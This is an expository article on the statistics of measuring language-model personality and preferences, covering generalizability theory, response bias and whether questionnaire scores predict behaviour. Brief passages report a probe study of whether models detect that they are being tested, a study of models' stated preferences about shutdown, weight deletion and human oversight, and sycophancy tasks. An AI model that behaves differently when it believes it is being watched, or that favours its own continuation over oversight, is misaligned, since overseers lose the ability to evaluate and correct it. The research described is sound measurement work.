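Some studies report partial eta squared, which divides an effect's sum of squares by the total of that sum and the unexplained sum of squares. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) found values of about 0.87 for the prompt's effect on a GPT model and 0.40 for its effect on a Llama model. The spread in scores that the prompt didn't account for was also four to seven times as large for Llama. This lowers Llama's partial eta squared even if the prompt shifts both models' scores equally, and the researchers withdrew a conclusion they had based on the comparison.

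### Generalizability theory

Eta squared describes only the prompts used in a study, but readers usually want to know whether the result would hold with other reasonable prompts. Generalizability theory addresses this question. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in 1963 for tests of people, and Robert Brennan later developed it.

The theory starts with the object of measurement, which is whatever the researcher wants to tell apart, such as the models in a comparison of models. Each feature of the test that could have been different, such as the prompt, is a facet. A facet is random if the researcher treats the tested versions as a sample from a larger set, and fixed if the conclusions apply only to the versions tested. Five paraphrases of an item are a sample of many possible ones, so item wording is a random facet. A rating scale can run in only two directions,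 so a study that includes both can treat direction as fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats individual writing tasks and raters as random, but the two types of task as fixed.

Prompts can be treated as a random facet only if they measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. This requirement is close to the rule that only equivalent choices belong in one multiverse.

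*Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for researchers who study biological signals, divides the analysis into two stages. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each source. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, for example one with more prompts.

The decision study can produce two coefficients, both between 0 and 1. For a study with n random prompts, the formulas given by Rast and Clayson (2026), in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, become

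ranking coefficient = V(m) / (V(m) + V(mp,e)/n)

absolute coefficient = V(m) / (V(m) + (V(p) + V(mp,e))/n)

V(m) is the variance between models, V(p) is the variance between prompts, and V(mp,e) combines the model-prompt interaction with the remaining variance, including noise. The ranking coefficient, called the generalizability coefficient in the theory, leaves out V(p) because a shift that all models share doesn't change their order. The absolute coefficient, or dependability coefficient, includes V(p) because the same shift would change an individual score, such as 4.2.

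### A worked example

Suppose that for agreeableness, the variance is 0.10 between models, 0.05 between prompts, and 0.20 for the interaction and residual combined. With one prompt, the ranking coefficient is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.20), or 0.33. With eight prompts, it is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.025), or 0.80, and the absolute coefficient is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.03125), or 0.76.

| Prompts | Ranking coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
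|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

A ranking coefficient of 0.33 means that if the researcher ran every model under two randomly chosen prompts, the two sets of scores would be expected to correlate at about 0.33. Psychologists often ask for 0.70 in research and at least 0.80 for decisions about individuals. Reaching 0.90 in this example would take 18 prompts.

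The absolute coefficient reflects the error in a single model's score. The typical error is √0.25, or 0.5 points on the rating scale, with one prompt and 0.18 points with eight. The same variances give the standard error of a difference between two models.

Repeating the same prompt helps much less if most of the residual is an interaction. Suppose 0.15 of the 0.20 is interaction and 0.05 is noise. Running one prompt eight times reduces only the noise, so the ranking coefficient rises from 0.33 to 0.39. Unlimited repeats would give only 0.40. Running eight prompts once each takes the same number of calls and gives 0.80.

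A single coefficient can also hide differences between models. The usual formulas assume that the residual variance is the same for every object of measurement (here, each model), and Rast and Clayson propose a method that drops this assumption. If one model in the example had a residual variance of 0.05 and another had 0.35, their coefficients with eight prompts would be 0.94 and 0.70. Such differences are realistic, since Tosato and colleagues found that smaller language models' answers varied more.

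The coefficients depend on which models the researcher includes. Adding a few very unusual models could raise the variance between models from 0.10 to 0.40. The ranking coefficient for a single prompt would then be 0.67, although the original models would be no easier to tell apart.

### Estimating the variances from a table of scores

The openness scores that Gupta and colleagues published for four models and six prompts are enough for a small example. With one score for each model and prompt, the estimated variance between models is

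V(m) = (M(model) − M(residual)) / number of prompts

M is a mean square, which is a sum of squares divided by the number of values free to vary. The subtraction removes the part of the apparent model effect that the interaction and noise alone would produce.

In those scores, the model explains 7% of the variation, the prompt 39%, and the interaction and noise together 54%. M(model) is 0.218, which is smaller than M(residual) at 0.338, so the estimated variance between models is slightly negative. Researchers conventionally set a negative estimate to zero, which makes both coefficients zero. If all 24 scores were random, the model would still be expected to explain 13% of the variation, which is more than the 7% observed. These scores therefore give no basis for ranking the four models on openness.

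Four models are too few for a precise estimate, so this doesn't show that the models were identical. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether models' safety scores held across different benchmarks and different software built around the model. With only five models, it estimated a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anywhere from useless to very reliable. A study that compares two models can't estimate the variance between models with any confidence, so it needs to judge the difference between the two directly.

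### What studies of language models have found

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports an extreme model-by-prompt interaction. The study examined a method for detecting whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers record the model's internal activity under prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use, then score how well the difference separates new examples of the two kinds. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind and paired them in all 36 possible ways around identical tasks.

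In four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in test-awareness scores. With one pair of prompts, the ranking coefficient was 0.018 and the absolute coefficient was 0.014. Unlimited test items would raise the ranking coefficient only to 0.021, whereas unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. Across prompt pairs, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to 0.939, so a researcher could have reported that larger models were either more or less aware of tests, depending on the pair used. All four models came from one family and the scores were not questionnaire answers, so the exact figures don't carry over to personality tests.

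The 36 combinations in Noël's analysis came from only twelve prompts, so they were not 36 independent samples. Treating them as independent gave a ranking coefficient of 0.629 for the full study, while the correct analysis gave 0.257. The same problem applies to a personality study that averages over 60 specifications built from five versions of each item. If the models' different reactions to item wording have a variance of 0.10, averaging over all 60 specifications reduces it to 0.10/5, or 0.02, rather than 0.10/60.

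In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) applied the theory to models' stated preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. The five instruments included a forced choice between two outcomes, a direct request for an exchange rate, and two tests that increased the downside of an outcome until the model stopped accepting it. Hung ran each instrument five times on eight models, but could fully analyse only five models because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too few scorable answers.

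Hung found that 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's depended on the instrument. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the same calculation gave 27.8% on average and never more than 44.2%. The ranking coefficient for a model's order of preferences was 0.051 with one instrument and one run, and 0.348 with five of each. Doubling the runs from five to ten would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

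That number is so high partly because the instruments measure different things. The two tests with rising costs correlated at 0.86, but the forced-choice test correlated with them at 0.01 and −0.29. Under Del Giudice and Gangestad's scheme, these instruments would be uncertain or non-equivalent choices. A researcher who varies only the paraphrasing of one questionnaire would probably need far fewer prompts, but could make claims only about that kind of questionnaire. The coefficient also varied widely across the outcomes included in the average. It was 0.894 for preferences about human oversight, but for four outcomes, including weight deletion, Hung could not distinguish it from noise.

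Messing found much smaller prompt effects in other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. In a second task, three models judged whether answers were safe. The average effect of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall estimate, but the interaction between prompt and judge accounted for 12.4%. Reporting only the average effect would have suggested that wording didn't matter, although it changed how the judges differed from one another.

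### When the model is the error, or the interaction is the signal

Differences between models can be a source of measurement error. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) used language models to rate interviews with 189 people, combining 11 open models with different wordings, answer formats and scoring rules to produce 880 ways to rate each interview. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, and stable differences between the people explained 10.5%. The ratings were meant to measure the people, so the model effect counted as error. The absolute reliability coefficient was 0.11 for one configuration and only 0.53 after averaging over all the models, wordings and answer formats.

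In Lin's results, the interaction between model and answer format (digits, letters or reversed letters) explained 15.8% of the variance. If a researcher used the same data to rank the models by how severely they rate people, the ranking coefficient for one format could be at most 30.0/(30.0 + 15.8), or 0.66. Other interactions would lower it further.

An interaction can also be what a researcher is looking for. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on qualities such as arousal and concreteness. They split the variation in ratings into the view all models shared, each model's tendency to rate higher or lower, each model's particular reaction to each word, and noise. The model-by-word interaction explained 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% to 34.0% depending on the quality. They treat it as evidence of individuality because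 a general preference for high numbers can't produce it. Meyer and colleagues separate traits from response bias in questionnaire answers for a similar reason.

Kriegmair and Wulff did not include the prompt as a source of variance, so some of a model's reaction to a word could be a reaction to that word in that particular prompt. A model's unusual ratings on one quality helped predict its unusual ratings on others, which makes a pure accident of wording less likely. A personality study would still need to vary both items and prompts to separate a model's reaction to an item from its reaction to that item in a particular prompt.

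### Comparing prompt artefacts with personas

Schwager and colleagues measured prompt artefacts against something that should change a model's answers, namely the person it is told to play. They gave the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad to 13 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. For each item, the researchers varied five parts of the prompt:

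| Part of the prompt | Five versions | Should it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Five people with different lives | Yes |
| Persona wording | The original description and four rewordings | No |
| Task instruction | Instructions adapted from earlier studies | No |
| Item wording | The printed item and four paraphrases | No |
| Option symbol | 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and x1–x5 | No |

Combining all the versions gives 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts per item. For each prompt, Schwager and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the five answers and rescaled them to add up to 1.

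They compared these probabilities using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement of probability needed to turn one set into the other, measured as the amount moved times the number of steps it moves. If a model always answers 3 under one prompt and always answers 4 under another, the distance is 1. The distance is also 1 if the model always answers 3 under one prompt but splits evenly between 2 and 4 under the other. Comparing average answers would miss this second change, because both averages are 3.

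Schwager and colleagues then calculated a version of eta squared from the distances. With N prompts and a distance d(i,j) between the answers to prompts i and j, the total variation is

SS(total) = (1/N) Σ d(i,j)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of prompts. To find how much one part of the prompt explains, they repeated the calculation within each group of prompts that share the same version of that part, and added up the results to get SS(within). The share that part k explains is

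R²(k) = (SS(total) − SS(within k)) / SS(total)

If all prompts with the same persona produced identical answers but the personas differed, R² for the persona would be 1. The artefact share of explained variation compares the four parts that should not matter with the persona:

ASV = Σ R²(artefacts) / (Σ R²(artefacts) + R²(persona))

Suppose the persona explains 20% of the variation, the instruction 15%, the option symbol 10%, the persona wording 3% and the item wording 2%. The last four are artefacts and explain 30% in total, while all five explain 50%, so the ASV is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. The ASV leaves out the other half of the variation, which comes from combinations of parts, such as an instruction that changes the answers only when the options are letters, so an ASV of 60% doesn't mean that artefacts cause 60% of all the variation.

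Instructions and option symbols usually changed answers more than either kind of wording did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions, and Llama models to option symbols. The persona explained more of the variation in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters the ASV was above 50% for some Big Five items. On the Short Dark Triad, the median ASV was between 80% and 100% for most models.

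Larger models did not always answer equivalent prompts more consistently. In the Qwen family, the average distance between answers to equivalent prompts fell from 1.05 in the smallest model to 0.58 in the largest. It also fell in the Llama family, but rose from 0.50 to 0.59 in the Ministral family and from 0.54 to 0.64 in the Gemma family.

### Why an unresponsive model is not robust

Some very small models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, barely reacted to certain changes in the prompt, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to a failure to process that part of it. The persona should have affected the answers, but it explained almost none of the variation in the smallest Llama model. That model's answers were still unstable, because changing the option symbols shifted them a lot.

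A model that answers 3 to every item would show no variation across paraphrases, but its scores would contain no information about its traits. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tasks with correct answers. A question that a model gets wrong under every prompt adds no variance, so the model seems more stable than it is. The paper therefore also measures sensitivity on only the questions the model answers correctly under at least one prompt.

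The shy-character instruction suggested for specification curves can serve as a similar check for a personality test. If the instruction doesn't lower a model's extraversion score, the score's stability under paraphrases is not evidence of a stable trait.

### Weak and strong personas

Comparing artefacts with personas is a demanding test only if the personas give the model information about the trait. One of Schwager and colleagues' personas is a 28-year-old who likes photography, yoga and mentoring, and puts off reviewing her finances. This description contains little information about narcissism, for example, so it is unsurprising that artefacts explained more of the variation than the persona did on the Short Dark Triad. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that thin descriptions could have increased the ASV.

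Their rewordings are not all equivalent either. One version of this persona omits the photography and yoga and adds financial struggles and "the heavy weight of economic pressure", which could reasonably lead a model to give more anxious answers. The difference probably had little effect on the main result, since persona wording was among the parts that changed answers least.

In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues got very different results with seven larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. They told the models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms and gave them a questionnaire about those symptoms. The persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the answers, the model 0.3% and the prompt 0.5%.

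The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The ADHD personas described the traits the questionnaire measured, and average scores on the 0 to 36 scale ranged from 1.2 for the low persona to 29.0 for the high one. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also varied only how the prompt described the persona, not the option symbols or the questionnaire's instructions, which had the largest effects in Schwager and colleagues' study. It is unclear whether the larger models were also more robust, because the studies differed in all these respects at once.

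The 0.5% also leaves out interactions, because Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' statistical model had no interaction term. The moderate persona's average score fell from 21.1 to 15.1 when the prompt described it with ratings instead of sentences. The same change raised the high persona's score from 28.2 to 30.1. These shifts partly cancel in the average effect of the prompt, so the 0.5% understates how much the prompt matters for the moderate persona alone.

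### What the artefact share leaves open

Schwager and colleagues' results apply most directly to small models playing characters. Their study treated differences between personas as the signal, whereas a model comparison is concerned with differences between models. A model could have a high ASV and still differ from another model in the same direction under every prompt, if both reacted to the prompts in the same way. To test this, a researcher could repeat the analysis with several models in place of the personas, give them all the same neutral system prompt, and estimate the model-by-prompt interaction separately.

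They also did not reverse the order of the answer options, a change that had large effects in several other studies. Including it could have raised the artefact share.

Another limit is that the results come from token probabilities, which can disagree with written answers. The calculation ignores the probability given to tokens that are not answers, which was 10% to 15% for most models and more than 30% for the two larger Ministral models. Qwen3 8B gave only about 0.1% to such tokens, so its first token would almost always have been an answer, but equivalent prompts still moved its answers by an average distance of 0.63 on the Big Five Inventory. Using token probabilities is therefore unlikely to explain all the instability, though a test with written answers would show how much remains.

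## Why a result can hold in every version of the test and still be wrong

Suppose model A scores higher than model B on extraversion in every specification of a carefully chosen multiverse. A researcher who concludes that A is more extraverted relies on two premises:

1. A scores higher than B in every specification.
2. The specifications have no error in common that could produce this difference by itself.

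A multiverse analysis tests only whether model A scores higher than model B in every specification. The inference that A therefore has more of the trait is much weaker, because the specifications usually have a lot in common. They use the same items or close paraphrases of them, the same kind of rating scale, and the same assumption that a model's description of itself reveals its traits. If one of these shared features biases the scores, the bias can appear in every specification.

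A result is robust if it holds across the reasonable ways of running the study. It is valid if the score measures the trait it is meant to measure. Robustness is necessary for a claim about a trait, but it doesn't establish validity.

### Two models with the same trait

Meyer and colleagues describe a simple way for a shared error to arise. In their measurement model, the answer x of model i to item j is

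x(i,j) = m + k(j)(θ(i) − m) + b(i) + ε(i,j)

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the model's trait. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is the model's tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of the item's content, and ε is noise. The trait raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while the bias moves both in the same direction.

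In this invented example on a scale from 1 to 5, A and B have the same trait but different biases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Response bias | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Average answer to forward-keyed items | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average answer to reverse-keyed items | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Trait score from forward-keyed items only | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Trait score from reverse-keyed items only | 2.4 | 3.4 |
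| Trait score from equal numbers of each | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If every item is forward-keyed, A leads by 1.0 under every paraphrase, because paraphrasing an item doesn't change its keying. Directional consistency is 100%, but the conclusion that A has more of the trait is false. If every item is reverse-keyed, B leads by 1.0 just as consistently, and the difference disappears when there are equal numbers of each.

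Most inventories fall somewhere in between. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected trait score is

θ + (1 − 2p)b

On the IPIP's 50-item questionnaire, A and B would tie on extraversion. A would score 0.4 higher on intellect, where 30% of the items are reverse-keyed, and B would score 0.6 higher on emotional stability, where 80% are. A researcher would find a stable personality difference between the two models even though their traits are identical.

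Reversing the order of the options exposes some biases but not others. If model A tends to choose whichever option comes last, reversing the order also reverses the bias's effect on its score, so the specifications disagree. If it tends to choose "agree" wherever that option appears, reversing the order has no effect and the false difference remains.

### Separating the trait from the bias

A researcher who has both kinds of item can estimate the trait and the bias separately. Let F be a model's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R its average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any recoding. Over many items the noise averages out, leaving

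F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b, and adding them removes θ. Solving each result gives the two estimates:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

For A, the half-difference gives a trait score of 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2, and the half-sum gives a bias of (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. A model that answers 4 to every item gets a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1, which fairly describes a model that ignores the items' content.

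The half-difference equals the ordinary trait score when a test has equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. On an uneven test, a researcher can get the same protection by averaging each kind of item separately and then averaging the two results. This method also helps when a model refuses some items. If A skips two of five reverse-keyed items and answers everything else, its ordinary score rises from 3.2 to 3.4 because it has answered more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items.

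These estimates depend on the bias being the same for every item, and they go wrong near the ends of the scale. A model with a trait of 4.8 and a bias of 0.8 should average 5.6 on forward-keyed items, but it can't answer above 5, so its estimated trait would be 4.5.

### How much of the variation is bias

Meyer and colleagues applied the model to a 300-item Big Five inventory. They compared 56 instruction-tuned language models with 20,993 people, and looked at the correlation between F and R across respondents. Under the measurement model this correlation is

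ρ = (V(bias) − V(trait)) / (V(bias) + V(trait))

where V is the variance between respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on forward-keyed items have low averages on reverse-keyed ones, and ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the two averages rise and fall together.

| Correlation between F and R | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
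|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 51 models that varied their answers | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| People | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

Rearranging the formula gives the bias's share of the variance as (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, this is 84% in models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, bias explains 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Without the five models that gave the same number for every item, the range for models is still about 78% to 87%.

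These percentages describe the raw answers and don't apply to every published trait score. On each scale in this inventory, 40% to 60% of the items are reverse-keyed, so recoding removes most of the bias. Neuroticism has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so the ordinary Neuroticism score keeps only a tenth of a model's bias. Much more bias remains on questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items. Even a balanced questionnaire may leave little to compare, because the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale.

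The usual response bias in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this bias. In language models, the direction of the bias varies. Meyer and colleagues found biases on both sides of zero, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" while others strongly favour "no". A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's score. The false differences between models are also largest when their biases are opposite.

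There is weak evidence that more capable models had less bias. Among the 46 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only weakly with size, and not significantly on any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

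Meyer and colleagues argue that the proprietary models look worse when compared with the average of all people because averaging removes noise from the human answers. But averaging also cancels real biases that point in opposite directions, which makes people look less biased than they are individually. The comparison with the median person is fairer to the models, though noise in each person's answers makes people look somewhat more biased than they are.

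### Why biased answers look reliable

Psychologists often check a questionnaire by asking whether its items agree with one another after recoding. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. A high alpha is supposed to indicate that the items measure one thing, but in language models that thing can be response bias.

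Suppose bias accounts for 85% of the systematic variance between models and the trait for 15%, with some noise added. Two items keyed in the same direction correlate at 0.63, because both the trait and the bias raise the correlation. Two items keyed in opposite directions correlate at −0.44 after recoding, because recoding reverses the bias in one of them. For the same models with the same traits, a test of ten forward-keyed items has an alpha of 0.94, while a test with five items keyed each way has an alpha of 0.26.

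Meyer and colleagues found that the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose. Across 29 instruments, which included 24 questionnaires and behavioural tasks about risk, the two measures correlated at −0.95. On tests with almost no reverse-keyed items, alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced tests, it was around zero or below. The same relation was much weaker in people, at −0.41.

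A researcher who saw only the Cronbach's alphas might drop the reverse-keyed items to make a test more reliable, but those are the items that expose the response bias. Behavioural tasks have the same problem, because a model that prefers the option labelled "B" appears risk-seeking whenever B is the risky choice.

Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis in ten administration conditions, varying whether the model could see earlier items, whether they took its answers from written responses or token probabilities, and the direction of the scale. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten. It was also nearly the same in smaller and larger models. Reverse-keyed items without negation gave similar results, so trouble with words such as "don't" is an unlikely explanation.

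The artefact itself is therefore robust by the usual standard. If a multiverse were built from those ten conditions but used only forward-keyed items, every version would contain the same kind of error.

The study has several limits. Meyer and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, and they tested the proprietary models in only one of the ten conditions. Ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions about that group. Many of the open models come from the same families, so the 56 are not as independent as 56 unrelated people. All the instruments were made for people, so models might show clearer traits on a test designed for them. Meyer and colleagues also did not preregister their hypotheses.

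### What balanced keying leaves in the score

Balanced keying corrects for a preference for one end of the scale, but not for a preference for the answer that sounds good. A model trained to be pleasant might agree that it sympathises with others and deny that it insults people, which raises its agreeableness score on both kinds of item. Meyer and colleagues point out that their method counts such social desirability as part of the trait.

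If models tend to give answers that make them look good, their scores on several traits should rise and fall together. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an early study, found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, and that their answers didn't separate into the five traits found in people.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested the same question on a much larger scale, with 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories suit language models. The original items did not meet their standard, but items adapted for models could meet it. They then gave the best inventory to all the models. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

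If four traits are almost the same measure, a model that scores higher on agreeableness under every prompt may only be higher on whatever the four have in common. That common factor could plausibly be social desirability, since comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that training moved scores towards desirable traits. If the scales are unevenly keyed, response bias could also move several scores at once and make the traits hard to tell apart.

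Zierahn and colleagues also found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Meyer and colleagues' figure of 81% to 90% is compatible with this, because it is the share of the differences between models that they attributed to bias rather than trait. Some models may still differ, and averaging over more items or runs can make a small difference easier to detect. But researchers should expect small differences, which a modest shared error could easily produce.

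### Whether less spread means better measurement

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problems of questionnaires by looking inside the model. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose a method based on activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. For extraversion, it works as follows:

1. Prompt the model to act in an outgoing way, in a reserved way and neutrally, and record its average activations under each prompt: h(pos), h(neg) and h(neu).
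2. Have another model judge how extraverted the outgoing and reserved answers are, from 0 to 100. The averages are s(pos) and s(neg).
3. Find how far the neutral activations lie along the line from h(neg) to h(pos), as a share c of the whole distance.
4. Compute the trait score as s(neg) + c(s(pos) − s(neg)).

To find c, they project the neutral activations onto that line:

c = ⟨h(neu) − h(neg), h(pos) − h(neg)⟩ / ⟨h(pos) − h(neg), h(pos) − h(neg)⟩

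The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions in two lists and adds the products. If the judged scores are 10 and 90 and the neutral activations lie halfway along the line, the trait score is 50.

Ma and colleagues tested three small open models with ten sets of prompts per method. Their method had the smallest standard deviation on every trait. The table shows averages and standard deviations, on a 0 to 100 scale, for two traits and two of the models when the wording or choice of questions changed.

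| Trait and method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 |
| Extraversion, 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 |
| Extraversion, judged free text | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 |
| Extraversion, activations | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Conscientiousness, 50-item questionnaire | 60.0 ± 7.2 | 62.5 ± 6.9 |
| Conscientiousness, 120-item questionnaire | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 77.7 ± 5.2 |
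| Conscientiousness, judged free text | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 97.7 ± 1.9 |
| Conscientiousness, activations | 87.6 ± 0.7 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |

The activation method gives the steadiest scores, but it scores Qwen slightly higher than Llama on conscientiousness, while the other three methods score Llama higher. A smaller standard deviation doesn't show which ranking is right.

The method's prompts can also all share the same error. Suppose two models have neutral activations halfway along their lines, but the second is worse at playing a reserved character, so its s(neg) is 30 instead of 10. The second model then scores 60 instead of 50, even though its neutral behaviour may be the same. Ma and colleagues claim that the method lowers variance, not that its absolute scores are correct. They acknowledge that the judge's preferences can affect the scores and that neutral behaviour may not lie on the line between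 the two extremes.

The comparison of spreads is also uneven because the researchers reworded the questionnaire items but used different questions for the other two methods. A more convincing test would be to train a copy of a model to be more outgoing and check whether the method detects a change that also appears in ordinary conversations. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers couldn't run it on most commercial models.

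### Whether scores predict behaviour

A trait score is more useful if it predicts what a model does outside the questionnaire. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether scores do this for 11 models, using four tasks covering risk-taking, sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings such as temperature and system prompt, then checked whether its questionnaire answers and its behaviour varied together.

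The Big Five did not predict behaviour. Of 88 correlations, three were significant, and only one of those had the expected sign. Broad traits predict single behaviours poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. But if every true correlation were 0.20, about 27 of the 88 should have been significant with samples of this size.

Kocielnik and colleagues got better results from questions about a specific behaviour, such as how carefully the model intended to play a particular card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation, excluding implicit bias, was 0.40. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive relation overall. In the sycophancy task, the earlier questionnaire had apparently influenced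 the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

These correlations are within models, so they show whether a change of settings that raises a model's score also changes its behaviour. They don't show whether models with higher average scores behave differently from models with lower ones, which is closer to what most comparisons of models claim. *AuAu* did compare models, and found essentially no correlation between scores on its closed questionnaire and the political views in the models' writing.

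Evidence about values is similar. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a 40-item values questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in situations taken from Reddit posts. The importance that models gave to ten values on the questionnaire correlated at 0.32 with the values behind their choices, compared with 0.41 for 47 people. A correlation across only ten values is very imprecise, so these figures don't show that models are less consistent than people.

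Every pair of models had almost the same pattern of choices in the situations, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, but their questionnaire profiles differed more. So a stable difference on the questionnaire might correspond to almost no difference in what the models recommend. The choices also varied less with prompt wording, but they barely distinguished the models. The models may agree so closely partly because some options were better advice, and averages over thousands of questions can hide disagreements about individual cases.

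In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues examined tests of sexism, racism and morality in 17 models and found moderate reliability across several variations of the items and prompts. Kocielnik and colleagues summarise the same study as finding a weak to negative relation between test scores and behaviour. If so, a model could look less sexist under every version of the test prompt and still write more sexist text.

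### The evidence in favour of personality tests

Serapio-García and colleagues made the most extensive case for validity in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4o and older models from the PaLM and Llama 2 families. For each model, they combined 50 short biographies, five item instructions and five ways of presenting the answers into 1,250 simulated respondents. Every respondent took two Big Five inventories and 11 tests of related characteristics, such as aggression and creativity.

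The study checked whether scores for the same trait agreed between the two inventories, and whether scores for different traits agreed less. It also checked whether each trait related to other characteristics as it does in people, so that agreeable respondents reported less aggression. The larger instruction-tuned models did well. In GPT-4o, scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.90 between inventories, and these correlations exceeded those between different traits by an average of 0.48. In the base versions of Llama 2, the correlations between inventories were close to zero.

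Response bias can't easily explain these results. The longer inventory has nearly balanced keying, and a general tendency to choose high numbers wouldn't make extraversion scores on one test correlate more strongly with extraversion than with agreeableness on the other. Serapio-García and colleagues could also raise or lower particular traits by describing a character with adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent". In 11 of 12 models, the intended level correlated at 0.80 or more with the resulting score. The characters also affected the social media posts the models wrote.

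However, the variation in these tests comes from different characters played by the same model. Suppose a bias adds 0.3 to every extraversion score that one model produces, whichever character it plays. The bias leaves every correlation in the analysis unchanged but raises the model's scores by 0.3 relative to other models' scores. Evidence that a test distinguishes between one model's characters therefore doesn't show that it correctly compares two models' default traits.

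The related tests were also questionnaires, and each came after the same biography and instructions. A model that understands what outgoing people are like can answer all of them consistently without being outgoing by default. The social media posts are better evidence because they aren't questionnaire answers, but the models were also told to play a character when writing them. Kocielnik and colleagues found that giving models characters made their self-descriptions steadier across conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those descriptions.

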